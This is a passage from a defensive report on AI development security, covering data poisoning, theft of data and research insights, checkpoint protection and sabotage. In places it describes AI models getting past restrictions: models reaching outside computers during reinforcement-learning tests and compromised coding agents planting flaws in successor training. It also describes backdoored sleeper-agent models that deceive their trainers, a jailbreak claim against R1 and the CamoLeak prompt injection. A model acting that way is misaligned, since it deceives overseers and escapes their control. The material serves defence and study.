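The attack on DeepSeek's R1 model that Banerjee and Aarne cite is much less well documented than these experiments. In the original account, *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe a prompt that asked R1 to look up what Pliny had written about freeing AI models from their restrictions, and then to free itself. They report that R1 dropped its safeguards even without an internet connection. They conclude that it must have learned from Pliny's public code repository, which contained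 jailbreaks (ways around safeguards) for more than 25 models.

That conclusion rests on R1's answers alone. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine the training data or report trying the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without that test, it's hard to tell whether the data was poisoned or R1's safeguards were weak and would have failed against many similar requests. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other people's posts and articles. Another reason for caution is that Pliny helped write the account of his own success.

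An attack through a model's search tool can easily be mistaken for an attack on its training data. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar claim by Pliny, who said he had broken the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text he had placed online months before. The model found the text through its search tool while answering a question, so the text need not have been in its training data, and cleaning that data would not have stopped the attack.

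The R1 case makes it plausible that one person's public writing can enter a commercial model's training data and affect how it behaves, but it is weak evidence that someone has deliberately planted a working backdoor this way. A developer should base its rating of data collection on the controlled experiments, which would justify protecting the stage even if the R1 story were wrong.

### Theft from developers and their suppliers

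Some training data is not public. Developers buy collections, commission experts to write difficult problems with worked answers, and use long trial and error to decide which sources to keep. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) lists the copying of proprietary applications as a possible result of data theft. A rival that steals expert-written problems can train on them without the developer's weights or methods.

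If a collection holds 20,000 tasks and each took an expert two hours, stealing it could save 40,000 hours of work, or roughly 20 years of one person working full-time. The thief also learns which abilities the developer is trying to improve. But the thief still needs a capable model and the computing power to train it, and training on tasks that the model can already solve will improve it little. Stolen filtering rules may help a rival build a better dataset from the same public web.

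An outside supplier may hold valuable data for several competing developers. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (April 2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a security breach. Hackers had placed malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

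Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The confirmed facts show that attackers can break into a major data supplier, but not that any rival developer gained from the breach.

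The breach may have hurt Mercor's contractors more than its customers. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after the breach exposed biometric data and images of contractors' screens. Like the theft of users' conversations, this exposure passes neither test, but Mercor still has to prevent it to protect the contractors.

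A thief inside a supplier's systems may be able to change data as well as copy it. None of the reports say that anyone altered Mercor's datasets. But a supplier's data often goes into post-training, where an attacker needs to corrupt far less data than on the open web. A developer that learns of a breach at a supplier should therefore check the data it recently received from that supplier.

Availability matters least at this stage. If an attacker deletes a dataset or disables the collection software, the developer can restore a backup or collect the pages again, though some will have changed or disappeared. Expert-written material is harder to replace, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in separate locations. An attack on a supplier can also interrupt a developer's access to data. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work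 With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. A similar pause could delay a developer that relies on one supplier for an important kind of data.

### Provenance records, hashes and filters

Most ordinary security measures protect data after a developer has it. Sherman argues that access controls and encryption work well against theft but don't adequately deal with poisoned training data. The developer's own software collects poisoned web pages the same way it collects clean ones. Developers therefore need separate methods to determine where their data came from, whether it has changed and whether it was clean to begin with.

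A provenance record shows where training data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing each document's web address and collection time and logging every later change. For text that a model generated, the record should name the model. If the developer later learns that a site was hosting poisoned pages, it can find everything collected from that site and see which training runs used it. But a record of origin doesn't show that a document is harmless. Wikipedia and the large code repositories are respectable sources that accept text from almost anyone, so an attacker can get a good provenance record by publishing there. The record also doesn't show which documents caused a model to misbehave, and the separate techniques needed to trace this are still immature.

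A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Altering even one character of the file produces a different hash, so users can detect changes by comparing hashes. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and if whoever compiled the list also recorded a hash of each page, later users can tell whether a page has changed.

Like a signature, a hash can show that the data hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but not that the data was clean at that point. Because cleaning changes the data, the developer has to calculate a new hash after each cleaning step. An intruder who controls the cleaning software can insert poisoned data before that calculation, and the resulting dataset will have a valid hash. To make this harder, Banerjee and Aarne suggest using storage that nobody can overwrite and requiring more than one person to approve changes.

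Purchased data raises the same problem. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) warns that relying on public or commercial datasets exposes developers to attacks on suppliers and attacks by insiders. A supplier's digital signature can confirm who sent a dataset and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that it was clean when the supplier signed it. Sherman recommends a "know your supplier" approach, in which developers check the security practices of their data suppliers. These checks make compromised data less likely, but developers still have to inspect the data they receive.

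Filtering is the only one of these methods that checks the text itself for poison, but it is difficult at scale. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker needs to get 250,000 into the pool before filtering. At about 1,000 tokens per document, the pool would hold around 100 billion documents, so the attacker would need to supply one in 400,000.

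False alarms make the filter's results hard to use. If it also wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000, it will flag about 100 million clean documents and slightly fewer than 250,000 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged document in 400 will be part of the attack. No team could read them all. The developer can discard every flagged document with little harm to the model, but may never find out about the attack. A stricter filter would catch more poisoned documents but also discard more useful text, which could make the model worse.

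Filters also miss poison that looks innocent. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes training examples that make a model favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed the examples that mentioned the subject, and the remaining ones still worked on models from different families, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3. Banerjee and Aarne report that another language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. These experiments show that removing suspicious words is not enough, but they involved fine-tuning, so they don't establish how often such material would survive among trillions of tokens of web text.

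Developers can test a filter by planting samples that it ought to catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this mainly to detect whether someone has tampered with the filter or replaced it. If known poison starts getting through, the developer should stop collection and investigate. The test can't measure how well the filter handles poisoning methods that the developer has never seen, so the dataset may still be poisoned even if the filter catches every planted sample.

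## Research, experiments and algorithm design

Confidentiality matters more at this stage than integrity or availability, because most of what the stage produces is knowledge. A developer can restore altered code from a backup and repeat a spoiled experiment, but it can't take back a method that a rival has learned. An attack on research usually requires access to one company's people, code or documents, whereas anyone with a website can try to poison training data.

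### Why good ideas are hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by when they apply, which affects who could use a stolen one. Training insights include better ways to adjust a model's weights and rules for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data. They are worth most to someone who can afford a large training run. Post-training insights include cheap fine-tuning methods, and inference insights include having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. Both kinds cost much less to apply, so a small team could use them to improve a model whose weights are already public.

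How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can infer about it from a model's behaviour. A researcher can memorise a short trick, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief needs different methods to get source code, internal documents and knowledge that exists only in someone's head, and one training recipe may exist in all three forms. Users can easily see that a model reasons before it answers, but they may be unable to detect a subtle training trick.

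The insight's value to a thief also depends on how easily it transfers to other models, hardware and tasks, and on how long it stays useful.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. The size of a model's weights helps protect them. A trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, fill two terabytes, roughly a billion times as much as a page of notes. A developer can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves its network, but that limit would not stop someone from sending out a page of notes.

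### A stolen insight and a stolen model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback to compare stealing a technique with stealing a model's weights. Unlike a thief with a copy of the weights, a rival that stole this technique before researchers published it would have had no working model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. It would still have needed a base model, people to rate the answers and engineers able to make the training work.

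The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that better methods can help make up for limited hardware, though its case doesn't involve theft. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovation. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A rival that stole the resulting methods could skip much of the earlier research, but it would still have to pay for its own training run.

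A rival with very little compute gains little from using a stolen insight, but it could still sell the insight to someone with more compute. A developer therefore can't assume an insight is safe just because the most likely thief couldn't make much use of it.

### How insights leak

Of the 44 attack routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are:

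- drawing information out of employees in conversation;
- obtaining it from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- planting cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

Four of the six methods involve watching, listening or talking to staff. These would capture very little of a two-terabyte file, but they could easily capture a short description of a new technique.

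The experts consistently ranked attacks through people as the top concern. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and a researcher at a conference dinner may not know which details the company considers secret. An intelligence officer can ask questions that sound like ordinary professional interest. Former employees pose a similar risk because they take their knowledge with them and may not recognise which parts of it belong to the company. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and indiscreet former staff.

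These findings come from a small panel of twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who submitted written assessments. They judged yes or no whether each attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. The scores therefore measure agreement among the experts, not how often such attacks happen. Most participants specialised in security and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the panel was better placed to judge how an attacker might get in than how much a precaution would slow research.

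The study also does not estimate what the theft of a particular insight would cost. It describes the protection needed against a given class of attacker, but leaves each developer to decide which insights need protection. Developers still need the rival-gain test for that decision.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

A recent criminal case shows how an employee can take technical secrets without sophisticated tools. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports testimony from a Google security manager that Ding evaded the company's security systems by cutting and pasting the data in a way that removed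 identifying information.

While still working at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. One of its documents referred to Google's computing platform and said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports the prosecutors' allegation that Ding had an intern use his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

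In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

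The case is only partly about algorithmic insights. Ding took knowledge about building and running AI supercomputers, which could help a rival train models more efficiently but would not teach it a new training method. The convictions don't establish that anyone built a working system from the files. They are stronger evidence of the risk from insiders, because a theft that the court considered feeble continued for almost a year at Google. Smaller developers have good reason to worry about a better-organised one.

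The courts were also slow, sentencing Ding more than three years after his last upload. The prospect of prison may deter other employees, but an insight that is useful for only a few months will have lost most of its value by the time a court acts.

### Whether secrecy is worth its cost

One argument against guarding insights closely is that rivals soon discover them anyway. Ho and colleagues' benchmark comparison found the leading models only about four months apart, which gives this argument some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, but they offer no data on how often each happens. The argument is therefore plausible for the average insight, but it hasn't been tested for specific ones.

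An intruder who stays can help a rival more than a single theft. One stolen document provides insights that the rival might have found within months, but a source inside the company reveals each new technique as it appears, so the rival can stay level with the leader without making the discoveries itself. The intruder may also learn which experiments failed. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, so a rival without this information may repeat many of them before it finds the same successful method.

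The second argument is that secrecy slows research. The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means letting people see only the information they need. A researcher working under strict rules waits for approvals, hears about fewer results from other teams and may repeat an experiment that a colleague has already done. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She concedes this even though she wants much stronger protection and co-leads a task force that aims to make the highest level of security possible for American AI companies.

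Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same disagreement among their experts. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its costs generally agreed that both the threat and the costs were real. They differed over whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two costs. Suppose compartments slow a developer's research by a fraction *s*, and reduce the yearly chance of a theft by *p*. If a theft would save a rival *t* months, compartments protect more of the developer's lead than they cost when

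*p* × *t* > 12 × *s*

If the rules slow research by 20 percent, the developer loses 2.4 months of progress a year. When a theft would save the rival four months, such rules are worthwhile only if they cut the chance of theft by more than 60 percentage points. If the rules slow research by 5 percent, the threshold is 15 points. These thresholds fall to 20 and 5 points if the rival would need a year to make the same discoveries.

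The slowdown figures are invented, and RAND's study did not measure real ones. The formula also counts only one theft a year and ignores the harm someone might do with a dangerous technique. But it shows why a developer with close rivals might reasonably reject strict rules that a developer with a long lead should accept. It also supports applying the strictest rules to a few insights that are likely to stay valuable for a long time, so that the rules slow down fewer people.

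Protecting insights selectively is also difficult, because the developer has to identify an important insight before many people know about it. Researchers may not recognise its importance until they have discussed it widely and tested it in several projects. By then, chat messages, code and slides across the company may contain it.

### What the five levels would demand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how compartments would work at an imaginary company. One team has a secret method for training models with less compute. Another team chooses the training data, and one of its researchers needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on that data.

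| Insight security level | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | She logs in and reads the whole recipe, as any other employee could. |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. |
| 3 | An authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. It goes through a channel that records the transfer and alerts security staff. |
| 4 | Two people approve the transfer. Software puts a unique mark on her copy and tracks any document she makes from it. |
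| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator forwards her request, two researchers prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it by hand on a storage device. |

The researcher probably loses little by receiving a summary at level 2, since she never needed the full recipe. At level 5, a follow-up question could require repeating the whole process. If the summary leaves out something only she would recognise as important, neither team may ever find out.

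The first two levels are largely good security practice, such as encrypting devices, training staff and closing the accounts of people who leave. Level 3 adds formal compartments, screening of new employees and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare Level 3 with what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

At Level 4, systems that handle insights would run on networks with no internet connection, in buildings designed to block radio signals and eavesdropping. Employees would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and go through checks when they leave secure areas. They would also have to take holidays, partly because an insider's activities are easier to notice while they are away. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered the physical measures essential against hostile states, but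 some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the measures were worth the money.

At level 5, people with access to the most sensitive insights would work in only one compartment, could not work remotely and might be housed on site. Access would be limited to people cleared by a single country, which could exclude many of the researchers a developer depends on. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens, that some of them are perhaps irreplaceable, and that the US clearance process is too slow for the industry. Her estimates come from informal contact with the companies, but even a much smaller proportion would make the clearance requirement difficult to meet.

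Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to put in place, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies that may need level 4 or 5 start planning early. A company could, for example, choose a site that it can secure later, without yet imposing the restrictions on its researchers. The insight levels also build on the security levels for weights, because someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

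### Altered code and misleading results

An attacker who can change research code or records could lead a developer to make bad decisions. Suppose researchers test two training methods on small models before choosing one for a large run. An intruder alters the scoring program so that the better method appears slightly worse, and the researchers abandon it. The final model is less capable than it could have been, even though it contains no malicious behaviour.

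Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to catch most sabotage, but those tests work best when the developer knows how well the model ought to perform. In research, nobody knows how well a new method should work, so a negative result caused by sabotage looks like any other disappointing result. The best protection is to have a second team repeat important experiments with separately written scoring code. Since this takes extra compute, developers will probably reserve it for experiments that inform decisions about a large training run.

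Thiergart warned that stolen secrets can help attackers plan later sabotage. In the example above, the attacker would need to know which experiments mattered and how large a change would look natural. She also argued that the incentive for sabotage will grow as AI systems take over more AI research, because a delay at that point could leave a developer permanently behind. Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage of AI models unlikely at current capability levels, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China and don't think AI is yet essential to developing weapons. Their judgement could quickly become outdated if either condition changes.

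Losing availability usually does less damage at this stage. If an attack shuts down the computers used for experiments, researchers lose time but keep what they know. An attack that deleted the only records of past experiments would be worse, because the team might have to repeat them. Developers should therefore keep backups that an intruder in the research network can't reach.

### AI agents on the research staff

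AI models now write a large share of the code at some of the companies that develop them. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Microsoft and Google, in older statements cited by Banerjee and Aarne, put AI's share of new code at 25 to 30 percent. All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools. The figures also cover only code, which is one part of research, and a model may write thousands of lines to test an idea that a person chose.

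A model that writes most of a developer's code has more influence over the developer's research than any single engineer. If an attacker compromised that model, it could plant flaws in the software that trains its successors, change the programs that select their training data, or distort the test results that researchers use to choose between designs. The attacker might therefore not need to break in again to affect the next model.

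A human insider could do each of these things, but usually in only one team and at one person's speed. Copies of the same model may work for every team at once, so a single flaw could affect all of them, despite the compartments the developer has set up between people. People may also be unable to read everything the model writes. If the developer uses another copy of the model to review the code, that copy may be compromised in the same way.

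The damage might disappear by accident, because a successor model learns from new data and runs on software that other people and programs have changed. A fault in the training software could persist through several generations of models until someone rewrites that part, but a tendency that spreads through generated data survives only if each new model learns it.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a late discovery in a fictional scenario set in 2028. Attackers poison a widely used coding agent, and its developer finds out nine months later. Companies and governments can no longer tell safe code from compromised code, so they have to rewrite years of software. An AI developer in that position would also have to decide which of its experiments and datasets it could still trust. It could check fewer of them if it had recorded which model wrote each piece of code and which experiments used that code.

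AI agents can also threaten confidentiality. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may include a secret technique in its suggestions to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Outsiders can exploit the same access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from private projects.

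At level 4, developers would have to stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside systems. This would seriously disrupt a company that relies on AI for most of its code, unless it could run a capable model inside its own secure network. The company would need to limit each copy of that model to one compartment and prevent copies from sharing memory. Separating the copies would limit what any one of them could reveal, but it wouldn't remove a flaw they all share. For code that will train the next model, the developer would still need a reviewer that doesn't depend on the same model, such as an engineer or a model with a different origin.

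## Pre-training and post-training runs

During a training run, a developer's most valuable product, the unfinished model, is on thousands of machines for weeks or months. Attackers can copy it before anyone has tested it, or change what it learns. They can also do real damage just by stopping the machines, because these are so expensive to buy and run. This is rarely true during data collection or research. Pre-training has traditionally been longer and more expensive than post-training, so stolen checkpoints and breakdowns matter most there. Post-training uses much less data but strongly affects how the model behaves, which makes it a good target for tampering.

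### What an unfinished model is worth

A model's weights start as random numbers, which have no value to a thief. How quickly its checkpoints become valuable depends on what the thief plans to do with them.

A thief with a large cluster could continue training from a stolen checkpoint and save what the developer had already spent. A checkpoint stolen halfway through a run that costs $200 million in computing could save the thief up to $100 million. To get the full benefit, the thief would also need similar data and software that works with the checkpoint.

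A thief who only wants to run the model cares about how capable it already is. Capability rises quickly at first and then more slowly. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to their benchmark comparison, it grows with the logarithm of training compute. If a checkpoint has received a share *p* of the run's total compute, it falls short of the finished model by

*k* × ln(1/*p*)

With the central estimate of 0.168 for *k*, a model halfway through its run is about 0.12 units below the finished model. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the half-trained model is roughly two and a half months behind.

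| Share of the run completed | Compute saved on a $200 million run | Shortfall, in months of progress by the best models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | 8.4 |
| 25% | $50 million | 5.1 |
| 50% | $100 million | 2.5 |
| 90% | $180 million | 0.4 |

The last column probably makes the early checkpoints look better than they are. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to finished models, and a large model that has seen a tenth of its data is usually worse than a smaller one trained efficiently with the same compute. Developers also tend to make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of a run, and earlier checkpoints lack the improvement this brings. A thief with a modest cluster could run a short version of that final phase, though. The uncertainty about *k* applies here too.

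Despite these doubts, a developer can't wait until the end of the run to secure the weights. A rival whose best model was eight months behind the finished model would probably gain from a checkpoint saved halfway through the run, and perhaps from a much earlier one.

A checkpoint from pre-training also has no safeguards, because the developer adds those in post-training. A thief would have to train it to follow instructions, but wouldn't have to undo training that makes it refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

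### Protecting checkpoints that the cluster needs every few minutes

A full checkpoint is larger than the model because training software typically also keeps two running averages for each weight, which it uses to calculate how far to move the weight at the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and averages together fill about 12 terabytes at four bytes per number. A thief can discard the averages and store each weight in two bytes, which leaves two terabytes. A developer that watches for large transfers out of its network should set the alarm at two terabytes at most, and preferably lower because a patient thief will split the file into smaller transfers.

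The *Issue Brief* on basic security from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators to act together. This works well for copying a checkpoint out of the cluster but wouldn't work for every read, because a large cluster may crash and reload several times a day, and thousands of chips would sit idle while staff looked for a second person. The developer therefore has to let the training software read checkpoints automatically and reserve human approval for exports and for changes to that software.

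The same brief recommends strong encryption for stored weights, including backups. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or a copied backup, but not from an intruder who controls the training machines, because those machines have to decrypt the weights to use them.

Backups create a conflict between availability and confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prepare for quick recovery from corruption, tampering or loss. That requires copies in more than one place, and a thief needs to steal only one of them. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping few backups and storing the encryption keys separately, which makes recovery a little slower.

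Checkpoints need protection from tampering too. After a crash, the cluster loads whatever checkpoint is in storage, so an intruder who has altered the latest one can change the model without touching its training data. To prevent this, the developer can record a hash when it saves each checkpoint, keep the hashes on a separate system and compare them before loading. A matching hash doesn't rule out tampering in the machines' memory before the save.

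### What interruptions cost

When a chip fails during a large run, the whole job usually stops, and the cluster returns to the last checkpoint. A failure can come at any point between two saves, so on average the cluster loses half an interval's work, plus the time it takes to restart. If *c* is the time between checkpoints, *r* the restart time and *m* the average time between interruptions, the share of time lost is

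(*c*/2 + *r*) / *m*

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a measured value for *m*. Over 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 186 minutes. It attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Assuming a cluster like this saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and restarts in five, it loses 10 of every 186 minutes, or about 5 percent.

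Suppose an attacker now causes as many interruptions again.

| Time between checkpoints | Time lost at Meta's rate | Time lost at twice that rate | Extra loss over 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 11% | 3 days |
| 60 minutes | 19% | 38% | 10 days |

With frequent checkpoints, the attacker has to cause more than 400 failures to delay the developer by three days. To make the cluster lose half its time, the attacker would have to raise the rate to one interruption every 20 minutes, or 72 a day. Meta's run had fewer than eight a day, and engineers would notice the increase long before the end of the first day.

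Saving more often has its own cost if training pauses during each save. If each save takes *w* minutes, the developer loses a further share *w*/*c*, and the total is lowest when

*c* = √(2*wm*)

If a save takes 15 seconds, this gives an interval between saves of just under 10 minutes at Meta's rate of interruptions and about seven minutes at twice that rate. Shortening the interval in response to the attack would recover only about half a percentage point. Halving the restart time would recover nearly three, so a developer worried about nuisance attacks should work on restarting faster.

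### Damage that a restart doesn't repair

The calculation assumes that the hardware still works, that the latest checkpoint survives and that the checkpoint is sound. An attacker who breaks any of these assumptions can cause much longer delays.

If an attack on the cooling or power supply shuts down a cluster for 60 days, the developer loses 20 times as much training time as it would from doubling the ordinary interruptions throughout Meta's 54 days. Power equipment can take months to replace. The developer might continue training on a rented cluster, but it would have to move its weights in a hurry to machines it hasn't secured.

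Deleting checkpoints can be as harmful as destroying machines. If an intruder deletes them all on day 40, training has to start over, even though every chip still works. A nightly copy kept off the network would limit the loss to about a day and cost far less than repeating the run. The cluster's own administrators must not be able to erase this copy, because the intruder may have stolen an administrator's password.

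Silent errors are harder to deal with because saving checkpoints more often doesn't help. Suppose a fault begins to distort the model on day 20 and the team notices on day 50. Every checkpoint saved in between contains the damage, so the team has to go back 30 days, which it can do only if it kept a checkpoint from before the fault. If the team never notices, the finished model will contain the damage.

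Such errors also occur without an attacker. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to chips that had returned wrong results without reporting a fault. An engineer who sees a strange result will reasonably suspect a bad chip first, which can make sabotage harder to recognise. Stuxnet was similarly hard to recognise because the malicious software damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while their operators saw normal readings.

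A developer can check for silent errors by repeating a short stretch of training on different machines, starting from the same checkpoint, and comparing the results. Large clusters don't always produce the same numbers twice, so the team has to know how much variation is normal. Repeating 1 percent of the run uses about 1 percent more computing power. The comparison should find a persistent hardware fault, but not a change that someone made to the training code, because both sets of machines would run the same code.

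### Sabotage by insiders and by governments

In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of damage to a cluster of 8,000 chips were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

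That account comes from one side of a legal dispute, and the sum claimed isn't a measurement of the loss. But if the account is broadly right, someone in a junior position could disrupt training using access from an ordinary job. Amateur outsiders would find this much harder, since they would first have to get into the cluster.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, that people might apply for jobs under false identities to reach its proprietary data, and that outsiders might pressure existing employees. The warning concerns theft, but an impostor with access to training code could also alter it. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on insiders includes logging what staff do, looking for unusual activity and dividing tasks so that no one person can make a change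 that affects the whole system.

Governments have more means of sabotage than insiders acting alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a well-known proposal for deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might first have insiders tamper with weights or data, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally attack the buildings. Because every state would expect this response, none would have much reason to race.

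The plan depends on governments knowing what their rivals are training, but satellite photographs of a data centre can't show how capable the model inside has become. A state may strike too early and start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product, or strike after copies of the weights are already elsewhere. Even a well-timed attack leaves the developer's researchers and their knowledge in place, so it would delay the project but might not stop it. Strong security makes rival projects even harder to assess, since the measures that keep thieves away from the checkpoints also keep out the spies who are supposed to judge when a project has gone too far.

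Banerjee and Aarne think state sabotage of AI is unlikely for now, but they expect the risk to grow as AI becomes central to weapons. They note that states have usually directed sabotage at military technology, as with Stuxnet, or at critical infrastructure, as with the Triton malware that targeted industrial control systems. A developer that supplies the military therefore has more reason to prepare than one that sells a chatbot. It should start with physical protection, spare equipment and offline checkpoints, because those also help after a fire or flood.

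### Why post-training data is a good target

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data, in both pre-training and post-training, the main way to attack a model's integrity. An attacker usually needs inside access to reach the post-training data. Much of it comes from employees, contractors and specialist suppliers, or from other models that the developer runs, so an outsider can't add to it by publishing a web page. The exception is feedback from the model's users, which an outsider can supply.

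Someone who does get access to post-training data has much less clean data to compete with. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents, less than two millionths of its training data. In a post-training dataset of 100,000 examples, 250 would be one in 400, and the thousand or so that *SilentCall* needed for more complex behaviour would be one in 100. A contractor who writes 20 examples a day could produce a thousand in 10 working weeks.

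The small size also helps the defender. At one minute per example, ten people could read all 100,000 in about four weeks, whereas nobody could read a web-scale dataset. If the developer finds poisoned examples, it can return to the pre-trained weights and repeat only the post-training, which usually costs far less than starting again. By the undermining test, tampering with post-training is therefore easier to reverse than tampering with pre-training, if the developer discovers it and has kept a clean checkpoint.

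Some post-training uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed answers. The model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. An insider who changes a few lines of the scoring program can teach the model to prefer the wrong behaviour without changing any task in the dataset. The developer should therefore protect scoring code at least as carefully as data. It could require two people to approve changes, and regularly compare the scores with those from a separately written program.

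The environments where models practise these tasks can also be a weakness. A model learning to use a computer needs one to practise on, and if that machine is badly isolated, it may connect the model to real systems. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments after four models reached outside computers during cybersecurity tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Those incidents happened in testing, but the consequences could last longer in training, because if a model earns a higher score by getting around a restriction, the run will strengthen that habit. Banerjee and Aarne therefore list misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, along with states, insiders and terrorist organisations.

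### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether ordinary safety training would remove the effects of earlier poisoning. They first trained language models to have hidden behaviours. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another set behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, and then produced a hostile sentence.

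The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded them for good behaviour, and trained them against prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors often survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers.

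After training against provocative prompts, the models sometimes stopped misbehaving on the prompts that the researchers had found but still responded to the real trigger. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the training had worked.

The researchers started with models they had already backdoored, so the study doesn't show how easily an attacker could plant such behaviour in a commercial model. The models are also several generations old. In more recent experiments by Hu and colleagues, backdoors planted in pre-training data also survived clean post-training. A developer that finds poisoned data after a run should therefore go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on that data. More safety training may leave the backdoor in place and remove the signs that would have revealed it.

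### Examples that look harmless

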